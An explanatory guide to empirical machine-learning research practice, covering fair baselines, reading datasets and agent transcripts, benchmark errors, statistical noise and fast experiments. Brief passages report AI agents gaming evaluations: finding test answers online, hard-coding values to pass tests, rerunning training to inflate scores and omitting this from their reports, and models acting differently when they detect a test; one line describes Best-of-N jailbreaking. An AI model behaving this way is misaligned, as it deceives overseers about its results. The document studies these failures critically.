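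Small errors in tuning matter this much because loss falls very slowly as computing grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in computing. By the same formula, speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by only about 1.2% in loss, or less than 0.04 when the loss is around 3. The two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of text, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement.

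In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) later replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix, and of each update, constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with this rule was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion parameters, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the settings for both runs by hand.

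A well-tuned old method can still do very well. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which each entry had to use one set of hyperparameters for nine tasks, from speech recognition to translation. An entry got credit for a task only if it reached a target score within a time limit. A variant of AdamW came first of 13, and a newer optimizer whose settings made it effectively the same as AdamW came second. The better of two versions of Muon came sixth because it missed the target too often, but it would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier.

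### Sparse autoencoders against simple tools

Sparse autoencoders, the interpretability method that Google DeepMind's team worked on in 2024, have had similar trouble with baselines. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The other task was steering, or getting the model to bring the concept into its answers. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines an AI judge's ratings of each answer's use of the concept, relevance and fluency.

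| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference-in-means takes the model's average internal activity on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction to look for or add. This very simple method beat the autoencoders at both tasks. Counting words did nearly as well as the best autoencoder version at detection, partly because of regularities in the test texts, which an AI model wrote.

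Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, concentrated on detection and looked for conditions that would favour the autoencoders. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on 113 datasets, both in ordinary conditions and with few examples, rare categories, wrong labels or unfamiliar kinds of text. Most of the tests measured whether someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data would do better with autoencoder probes among the options. In ordinary conditions, this person would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. Adding autoencoder probes didn't improve the average under the harder conditions either.

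A weak baseline nearly misled the researchers. At first, autoencoder probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the researchers let these probes use every word of a text instead of only the last, but the baselines still used only the last word. After they built a baseline that also used the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. Similarly, an autoencoder feature helped them discover wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but they then found that ordinary logistic regression could do the same. They conclude that researchers should put as much effort into baselines as into the new method. In their own comparison, they put more effort into the baselines, trying five kinds of classifier there but only logistic regression on the autoencoder features, and they accept that more work on the autoencoder probes might help.

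Some of the poor steering results may come from bad labels. A sparse autoencoder produces features without names, and AxBench relied on descriptions written by an AI model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but didn't match prompting. However, they didn't rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher too.

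Researchers can also use a baseline to test a metric. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with an important part frozen at random values, or allowed to move only a limited way from them. If the standard metrics reward meaningful features, these versions should do much worse than normal autoencoders. But they scored about the same on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing what a model says about a fact (0.73 against 0.72). The rest of each autoencoder still learned normally, so the test is less severe than it sounds, but it suggests that a good score on these metrics is weak evidence that the features are real.

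### What makes a comparison fair

To be tuned equally, each method should get a similar number of attempts over a sensible range of values, not identical settings. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would handicap one of them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine settings to tune for AdamW, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

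Unequal tuning can produce a gain by chance. Suppose the student's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. If she tries 20 versions of her method, none of which makes any difference, the best will beat the average by about 1.9 standard deviations, or nearly a point. A baseline run only once doesn't benefit from this selection. She should choose the best version on validation photographs, give the baseline 20 attempts as well, and compare the two winners on the test set. Readers often can't tell from a paper whether the baseline was tuned this way. The introduction to a tuning guide from Google says that papers "gloss over the process" behind their final results to tell a cleaner story.

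The methods should also use the same amount of compute. Adding mirrored copies doubled the student's training photographs. If she then made the same number of passes through the data, the second network trained for twice as long, which could explain its extra point. She can check by training the original network for twice as long too. Kasimbeg and colleagues rank optimizers by elapsed time because some take better steps but need longer for each one. One version of Muon scored slightly better when they counted steps instead. Both methods also need to finish training before the comparison, since an optimizer that leads halfway through can lose by the end.

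The last requirement is several random seeds. A seed fixes the random parts of a run, such as the starting connection strengths and the order of the photographs. Karpathy keeps one seed while looking for bugs, so that running the code twice gives the same result. One seed isn't enough for a comparison, because it might happen to suit one method. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results over five seeds, with one important setting chosen beforehand on a sixth. In one configuration, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.002 to 0.005 on probing tests and 0.009 for the overall score on a fact-editing test.

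With five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 0.009, two averages have to differ by about 0.013 to be significant at the 5% level. By that standard, the 0.01 gap in fact-editing between normal and partly random autoencoders is just noise. The gap of 0.03 in probing looks real, so normal autoencoders probably do learn something useful, though not much. (Both papers tested the same layer of the same model, but the autoencoders differed.)

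### When to keep working on a method that loses

A baseline may win because people have spent years improving it. The early winners of ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, relied on hand-designed features. In 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat them easily, using over a million labelled images and fast graphics processors. A researcher who had compared the two approaches on a small dataset a few years earlier could reasonably have concluded that neural networks weren't worth the effort.

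Researchers can easily use this story to excuse any failure, so it helps to ask whether they can name the handicap and test the method without it. Saying only that the method is young gives them nothing to test. In the work on Muon, Qiu's group suspected the scaling of its settings, changed it and kept the speedup on larger models. Wen's group suspected weight decay and recovered much of the speedup by replacing it.

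The method may also have a benefit that the comparison doesn't measure. Difference-in-means and probes need labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first, whereas sparse autoencoders need no labels and may find something nobody was looking for. Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering with them "controlled damage" to a model, of little use in a product but useful to researchers checking what a feature does. Any such benefit needs its own test and baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried using sparse autoencoders to find wrong labels and misleading patterns in a dataset, simple probes also worked for both.

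The student faces a small version of this choice. A simple alternative to her tint training is automatic colour correction, which takes a few lines of code and rescales the red, green and blue in each photograph so that their averages match. Suppose it cuts evening false alarms from 20% to 8%, while her method, after equal tuning, cuts them only to 10%. She should first try the two together, since her method may still improve on colour correction alone. If it doesn't, she might notice that the correction fails when a green leaf fills the picture, and predict that her method will do better on close-ups. That would justify spending another few days testing the prediction, on close-ups she chooses before seeing either method's results on them. If she can't predict where her method will do better, she should use the colour correction.

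## Reading the raw data and the model's outputs

The leaf student has to look at the photographs her model got wrong to find out that colour correction fails on close-ups, because her score would be the same if the failures had nothing in common. Karpathy, Perez and Nanda all tell people to look at individual examples, and recent audits of well-known test sets show how much researchers miss when they look only at scores.

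### How to read a dataset

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy tells people to inspect the data before they do anything else, including setting up baselines or touching the neural network code. He spends hours scanning thousands of examples, and has found duplicates, corrupted images and wrong labels. He also pays attention to how he classifies the examples himself. If the student does the same and finds that she judges a leaf by the texture of a few small spots, she knows not to shrink the photographs so far that the spots blur.

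He then writes simple code to sort and filter the examples by any property he can think of. The outliers, he says, "almost always uncover some bugs" in the data or its preparation. The student might look at the twenty darkest photographs and the twenty smallest files. Once she has training code, she should also display the images exactly as they enter the network, because the code may have cropped or recoloured them.

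For the main reading, she should draw photographs at random, since the first 200 files may all come from one farm on one morning. She can hide the agronomist's labels, assign her own and compare the two. This gives her a rough estimate of human performance, and the photographs they labeled differently are good candidates for a second opinion.

### How to read transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a task. It can be very long for an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, set out principles for reading such records. Combined with the advice from Perez and Nanda, they suggest this procedure:

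1. Decide what the reading is for, and check that the transcripts include everything the model saw, especially its instructions.
2. Draw a random sample that includes successes as well as failures.
3. Read 30 to 50 transcripts before computing any averages, and write a sentence or two about each.
4. Group the notes into categories, and define each one precisely enough for someone else to apply it.
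5. Count the categories, separately for successes and failures.
6. Build an automatic measure for the categories that matter. It could be a keyword search or an AI model with written instructions. Perez recommends some such proxy metric when there are too many outputs to read.
7. Label a fresh random sample by hand, without seeing the measure's answers, and compare.

The researcher reads the transcripts before seeing the averages because someone who already knows which method won will tend to judge its mistakes more leniently. The last step requires new transcripts because a definition adjusted to fit the first 50 will fit them whether or not it fits others.

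### Errors in widely used test sets

Thousands of people can use a dataset without anyone reading it closely. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites earlier audits that found errors in standard test sets. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten test sets, and that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular exam for language models, contained errors. The Jais team then audited 15 Arabic test sets and removed 5.3% of their 69,168 items overall, and 18.2% of the items in one set.

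Frequent label errors change what a score means. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an audit of a collection of scanned pages that models sort by document type, which found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. A model that always named the correct type would therefore score only about 89.5%, and a model that scores 98.8% must be reproducing most of the wrong labels.

Corrections can also change how models rank. POPE tests whether models can tell which objects are in an image. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled it, and some of the top-scoring models fell to the bottom of the ranking. Sometimes the fault is in the scoring program. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that 47.7% of one model's "errors" on a set of questions about images were acceptable answers that the program had rejected.

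Programming benchmarks have had some of the worst problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a fault in real software, and hidden tests check the fix. Experts screened the tasks in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. One task's tests required a function name that its description never mentioned.

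OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

These percentages depend on which items the auditors chose to read. The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 tasks audited. Those 82 are 16% of the full 500, but the other 362 tasks weren't audited. Reading failures is an efficient way to find errors, but it can't give the overall error rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong, so it says the overall rate "remains unmeasured".

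Auditors who read only failures also miss the errors that raise scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes, which suggests that the model had seen the solution in training.

Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents. When they excluded those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents. The excluded tasks must therefore have averaged only 1.6%, as one would expect if the tests had marked correct behaviour as wrong. But the researchers had developed their criteria partly by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are flawed. They did check each task by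 hand, and later learned that another team had found many of the same errors.

### What the agents had actually done

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then had an AI model read 2,184 of the transcripts from four of the benchmarks, using written criteria they had refined.

In eight cases, an agent found the answer to a test question online instead of working it out. Other agents wrote plausible values into their code to pass the tests. Some booked flights with the wrong credit card, an error that scores no worse than giving up.

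The reading also exposed a mistake in the official software for τ-Bench. One agent came with a file of worked examples, some of which were from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard them all. They might have saved the money by reading the first few prompts for an hour.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful ones. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, obstacles such as a crashing browser appeared in 56% of failed runs and only 2% of successful ones. This doesn't prove that the agents would have succeeded without those obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues note that they would have to replay each run with the problem fixed to find out. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, tool errors don't explain why some runs solved nothing. At least one error appeared in 98% of those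 runs, but also in every run that solved part of a problem. Someone who had read only the runs that solved nothing would probably have blamed the tools.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper whose result depended on why models had scored zero. They gave puzzles to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

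Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. As the models approached that point, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the grading program couldn't distinguish a model that was unable to solve a puzzle from one that chose not to write out thousands of moves. In one output, which someone else had posted on Twitter, the model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models usually got it right. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the models had scored zero on impossible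 puzzles. Lawsen had run only a few trials and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that the paper was meant as satire.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended their conclusion. Most of the models they tested already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. On Hanoi with 8 disks, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help. They also argued that writing a program to solve a puzzle is a different ability from carrying out the steps.

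Lawsen's own arithmetic partly supports them. At about 10 tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to solve 12 disks, yet most of the models failed before 9. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early because they incorrectly estimated how much room they had. Stopping early could explain an incomplete answer, but it doesn't explain a wrong move a sixth of the way through.

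Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi moves a few at a time, so that length wouldn't matter, and the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On River Crossing, it easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with a boat for three and four or, especially, five pairs, although those puzzles have solutions. The critics were right about the impossible puzzles, but the original paper was largely right that length limits don't explain the Hanoi failures. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

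Shojaee and colleagues could have caught the impossible puzzles before running anything. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one bank or the other, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, and a computer can search them all in under a second. To check the explanation based on length, a critic could have drawn 50 failed Hanoi answers at random and counted how many contained a wrong move and how many just stopped, which would have been much better evidence than one quoted remark.

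### How much reading is enough

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all transcripts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random ones is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 | Chance of seeing it in 300 | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

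The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate when a reader finds no cases. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so a researcher who sees no cases in 100 transcripts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. That may be low enough for some uses, but a 3% rate would mean 30,000 cases in a million conversations.

A few dozen transcripts are therefore enough to learn the common ways a model fails. A researcher can reasonably stop when the last 30 have added no new category, because the categories still unseen probably make up less than 10% of the total. A researcher needs hundreds or thousands of transcripts to claim that a model almost never does something.

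Estimating how often a problem occurs also takes more reading than spotting it. If 24 of the student's 60 errors are on evening photographs, the share is 40%, give or take about 12 percentage points. She also needs to know how many of her correct answers were on evening photographs.

The formula assumes the reader never misses a case. If a reader catches only a share s of them, the number needed is about 3/(p × s). Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, assume that people catch 80% of flaws and an AI reader 50%. To rule out a flaw rate above 5%, a person would need to read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw, and the AI reader about 120.

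It also assumes the transcripts are independent. If 100 transcripts come from ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the behaviour depends mainly on the task, they may provide little more information than ten independent ones.

### How reading can mislead

People remember striking examples and overestimate how common they are. The agents that looked up test answers are a striking example, but the eight cases were 0.4% of the transcripts that Kapoor and colleagues had the AI model read. Counting cases before drawing a conclusion guards against this mistake.

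A writer can also mislead readers by quoting selectively, even without meaning to. The remark about stopping early is real, but readers can't tell from it whether such remarks appear in half of the failures or in one in a thousand. It helps to give the count next to the quotation and to publish a random set of transcripts.

Ambiguous text is harder to deal with. The student thinks that evening light causes her errors, so she will see a yellow tint in photographs that someone else would call normal. She can mix correct and incorrect photographs, hide which are which, and ask a second person to judge the light too. They should then correct their agreement for chance:

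κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose they agree on 90% of the photographs, and each calls 10% of them yellow. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%. So κ is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44, which suggests they need a clearer definition of yellow.

Careful reading also can't correct for an unrepresentative setting, since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

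### What AI readers add and miss

Nobody can read everything modern agents produce. The runs by Kapoor and colleagues contain 2.5 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 60 years of full-time work to read them, though much of the text is probably repetition.

AI readers make much larger audits possible and can find problems that people overlook. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them, and in 42.2% of the tasks on safety and alignment. Mohl and colleagues built AI readers that found confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people reading at random would probably have missed.

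But the totals depend heavily on which model does the audit. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five AI models audited the same 50 tasks, and each reported between 43 and 114 problems. Some of the 25.7% are therefore probably false alarms, and a different auditor might have reported a very different figure.

AI readers also miss errors, sometimes on data that other models struggle with. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares AI judges with a human annotator on image labels. The judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that the annotator found. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, they missed nearly all of them. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, compared with 200 in the AI-assisted review. The engineers cited tests that let incomplete solutions pass in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted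 review.

People who read only the examples that an automatic method flags may miss most of the errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a method that flagged 450 of 8,552 comparisons in an alignment training dataset. Flagged comparisons were wrong about 1.7 times as often as random ones, but the method flagged only about 5% of the dataset, so it would have caught about 9% of the errors.

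To validate an AI reader, people have to check some of the transcripts it flagged and some that it didn't. Kapoor and colleagues checked 31 to 49 flagged runs for each of three criteria and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. Even if all 31 flags in a sample are correct, the false alarm rate could still be 9%. They didn't measure how many cases the AI had missed, because the transcripts were so long.

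People checking the AI's answers should also judge the transcripts before they see those answers, as OpenAI's engineers did. The reviewers who labelled the final test set for Mohl and colleagues could see the AI readers' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Suppose an AI reader flags 150 of 10,000 transcripts, and a careful check confirms 135 of the flags. The researcher then reads 300 of the 9,850 unflagged transcripts and finds no missed cases. As many as 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still be missed cases. That would be about 98 transcripts, so the AI reader may have caught fewer than 60% of the total. If she needs a tighter bound, she can write looser instructions that flag 1,000 transcripts and read a sample of the extra 850, where missed cases are more likely to be.

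## Running fast, small experiments

After an afternoon of reading, the leaf student usually has several suspicions and needs an experiment to test each one. If every experiment depends on the result before it, the total time is roughly

T = k(r + h)

where k is the number of rounds, r is the time one run takes, and h is the time she needs to study the result, choose the next step and write the code. With 12 rounds, two-day runs and half a day of her own work per round, she needs 30 working days. If she shortens each run to two hours, she needs 9. Even with instant runs she would still need 6, because her own work now takes most of the time.

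Extra computers shorten this chain only if she runs every possible follow-up alongside the first experiment. If each result is a yes or a no, she can cover three rounds in one night with 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments, only three of which will matter. But results often raise questions she couldn't have listed in advance.

### The overnight cycle

Perez advises in *Tips for empirical alignment research* that experiments people run often should take no more than about 16 hours. A run that starts at 6 pm then finishes by 10 am, which leaves the day for reading the result and preparing the next run, so a researcher gets five results in a working week. A 30-hour run that starts on Monday evening ends at midnight on Tuesday, so she reads it on Wednesday and gets two or three results a week. Cutting a run from 14 hours to 10 may save no time, since she is asleep when it finishes. Cutting it to three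 hours lets her do a second run the same day.

He suggests several ways to shorten a run:

- Use a smaller model, such as a Llama model with 7 billion parameters instead of 65 billion.
- Test on 1,000 examples, or even 300, instead of a full test set.
- Shorten the prompt, and get the model to give shorter answers.
- Check that the model stops writing where it should, since it may be producing far more text than anyone needs.
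- When fine-tuning, train only a small set of added parameters, or make fewer passes through the data.

Nanda gives similar advice for interpretability, where simple experiments on small models can take minutes. He debugs code on the smallest model available before running it on the one he cares about, and trains on a little data first to see whether there is any sign of an effect. He also looks for the fastest way to find out whether a direction is doomed, which is often to run several rough experiments that test the idea from different angles. Late in a project, when he knows which experiment matters, he is more willing to wait for a slow, conclusive one. This approach assumes that a failure does little harm, which isn't true of problems that allow no second try.

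Researchers can decide what to leave out by separating what the week's question needs from everything else. *Velocity in Research*, a set of slides from Michael Bernstein's Stanford University course, calls these the core and the periphery. Researchers choose one question for the week, sprint to answer it, and keep all other requirements to a minimum for now.

Suppose the student wants to know whether varying the tint reduces evening false alarms on an unfamiliar farm. The core is a farm the network hasn't seen, real evening photographs, and a count of both false alarms and missed infections. The phone app is periphery, so she can use a folder of photographs on her laptop instead. She can also use a network too large for a phone and type in the time of each photograph by hand. She can't replace the evening photographs with midday ones tinted yellow, because she is partly testing whether the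 artificial tint resembles evening light. Shrinking the photographs would speed up training, but if it blurs the rust spots, it changes the core of the experiment.

People can also go too fast. Nanda warns that sloppy code can cause bugs that take more time than it saves. Perez favours speed over tidy code until poor code is clearly slowing the project down, at which point he wants people to fix it. Silent bugs are different because nobody notices them slowing the project down. Karpathy's checks on a tiny network take minutes, so the student can run them even in a one-day experiment.

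### The price in noise

A smaller test set gives a noisier score. If a model answers a share p of all possible questions correctly, and the researcher tests it on n random ones, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points with 300 examples and 1.6 with 1,000. A score of 50% on 300 examples therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 56%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

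For detecting a large effect, 300 examples are plenty. If a new prompt raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, the gain is more than three times the standard error of the difference, even when the two scores come from separate samples. Perez takes the figure from his work on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The minimum for clean trends in that contest was 300 examples, and he calls 1,000 "pretty safe".

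When a researcher tries many variants and keeps the best, its score tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose she tests 20 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on separate samples of 300 questions. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. As with the student's 20 equally good versions of her method, the best score will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average by chance, so the winning prompt will look about 5.4 points better than it is. Fast experiments make this worse because they let her try more variants.

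She can reduce the noise a great deal by testing all the variants on the same questions. Some samples happen to contain more easy questions than others, and with a shared sample this luck affects every variant equally. Only the questions that one variant gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. If d is the share of such questions and two variants are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference between them is

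√(d/n)

With d = 10% and 300 questions, that is 1.8 points, compared with 4.1 for separate samples. To match this precision with separate samples, she would need 1,500 questions per variant.

| Noise, in percentage points, at 50% accuracy | 300 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Standard error of a difference, separate samples | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Standard error of a difference, same examples (d = 10%) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
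| Exaggeration of the best of 20, separate samples | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Exaggeration of the best of 20, same examples (d = 10%) | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Using the same questions for every prompt also helps her pick the best one. If one prompt really is 3 points better than the other 19, it comes first about two thirds of the time when all 20 are tested on the same 300 questions, but only about a quarter of the time when each is tested on a separate sample of 300.

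Neither method removes the exaggeration in the winner's score. For that she needs a held-out test, on questions she didn't use to choose the prompt. The luck that helped the prompt win on the first 300 questions doesn't carry over to new ones, so its new score is right on average. A drop is normal, and if all 20 prompts are equally good, she should expect the whole lead to disappear.

A practical routine is to screen all 20 prompts on the same 300 questions, keep the best four, and compare those with the baseline on 1,000 new questions. A prompt that is truly 3 points better will be among the four about nine times in ten. The routine takes 11,000 model answers, including the baseline's 1,000, while testing all 20 prompts and the baseline on 1,000 questions would take 21,000. Choosing among four still exaggerates the winner's score by up to about 0.7 points, so a published score should come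 from a third set of questions. Each reuse of a held-out set to choose between variants makes its scores a slightly less reliable measure of performance on new questions.

The formulas cover only the random variation from sampling test questions. Training seeds add further variation, which she can't average out by using more test questions.

### When small experiments mislead about large ones

A small experiment can give a precise answer that is wrong at a larger scale. Suppose two training methods have losses that fall at slightly different rates as compute grows:

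A: 3.00 × C^(−0.05)

B: 3.05 × C^(−0.055)

Here C is the amount of compute relative to the smallest run.

| Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.050 |
| 10 | 2.674 | 2.687 |
| 100 | 2.383 | 2.368 |

B overtakes A at about 27 times the compute. A researcher who tests both methods only at the smallest size will drop B. If she tests at two sizes, she sees the gap shrink from 0.050 to 0.013, which is a reason to try a third size. The extra runs only help if results vary little enough between seeds. With a seed-to-seed variation of 0.02, she couldn't tell whether the gap had shrunk.

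Perez advises plotting results like these on logarithmic axes, where a power law (a relationship like the two above) appears as a straight line that researchers can extend to larger sizes. They can miss the line if they plot the wrong quantity. Best-of-N jailbreaking tries many variations of a forbidden request until a model complies. Perez and his colleagues saw no power law in its success rate until they plotted the negative logarithm of that rate against the compute used, with both axes logarithmic.

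A small model may also be too weak to reveal a difference between training methods. If it scores 25% on questions with four options, it is doing no better than guessing, and a good method will look the same as a bad one. The student would have this problem if the network were so small that it called every leaf healthy. Before comparing methods, it's worth checking that the small baseline scores clearly above chance and clearly below perfect.

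In a well-known 2021 study, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested many proposed changes to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and found that most made no meaningful difference in Google's code. The study mainly tested whether gains carry over to other code and tasks, so it is weaker evidence about whether they hold as models grow. The recent optimizer studies test that more directly. In one, a speedup shrank as models grew, but in another, where the researchers adjusted the settings for each size, the speedup held steady. So a small run can correctly show that a method helps even if its settings don't suit a larger model.

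Results from some small experiments transfer well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Each agent tested a method by training a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

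That is encouraging for anyone who works with half-hour runs, but 4.7 times the compute is a short extrapolation. In the invented example above, a researcher who scaled up the smallest run by that much would still prefer A. The results also cover only the best methods found, so they don't show how often an average improvement from a half-hour run would hold with more compute.

A researcher can reasonably reject ideas at the smallest size where the baseline works, then test the remaining ideas at two larger sizes, checking the settings again at each. The largest runs should be as close to the intended scale as the budget allows. If a student plans to train on 100,000 photographs, a comparison on 500 may favour the method that copes best with little data, an advantage she won't need when she trains on the full set.

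### When AI agents run the experiments

An agent can write the code, start the run and read the score while the researcher sleeps. This removes most of h from the formula T = k(r + h), so a project can go through dozens of rounds in a night. The researcher still has to choose which questions deserve those rounds and check the results.

Agents do best when each round ends with a reliable score. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks the agents used, and the agents' best methods beat the researchers'. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve the agents' results. But the researchers probably had far fewer attempts, because at half an hour a run, eight hours is enough for at most 16 runs in a row.

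An agent that runs experiments quickly can still get stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stopped improving at very different scores, and that much more compute didn't close the gaps. The agents seemed to keep exploring similar solutions. The remedy was to periodically split a run into parallel copies that kept the files but not the conversation, then continue from the copy with the highest score after a fixed period. Over 13 tasks, this raised the average normalized score by 44% relative to using the same compute to run several independent agents and keep the best. A human team might get some of the same benefit by giving the code to a colleague who hasn't heard why the current approach is supposed to work.

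Agents have been less successful when they had to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to develop a new training technique. The target was the improvement reported in a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of that improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable's achieved none.

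Both agents had also exploited the noise described above by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made useless changes look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Epoch's researchers had to check every result by hand.

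Cheap experiments can also be badly designed. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 computer science papers at a cost of about $9 each. They gave the agents short guidelines for each stage, drawn partly from Schulman's guide and Peyton Jones's advice on writing. In about half of the papers, the agents presented quick, underpowered first experiments as final results, for example using a single small dataset, one model size or one random seed.

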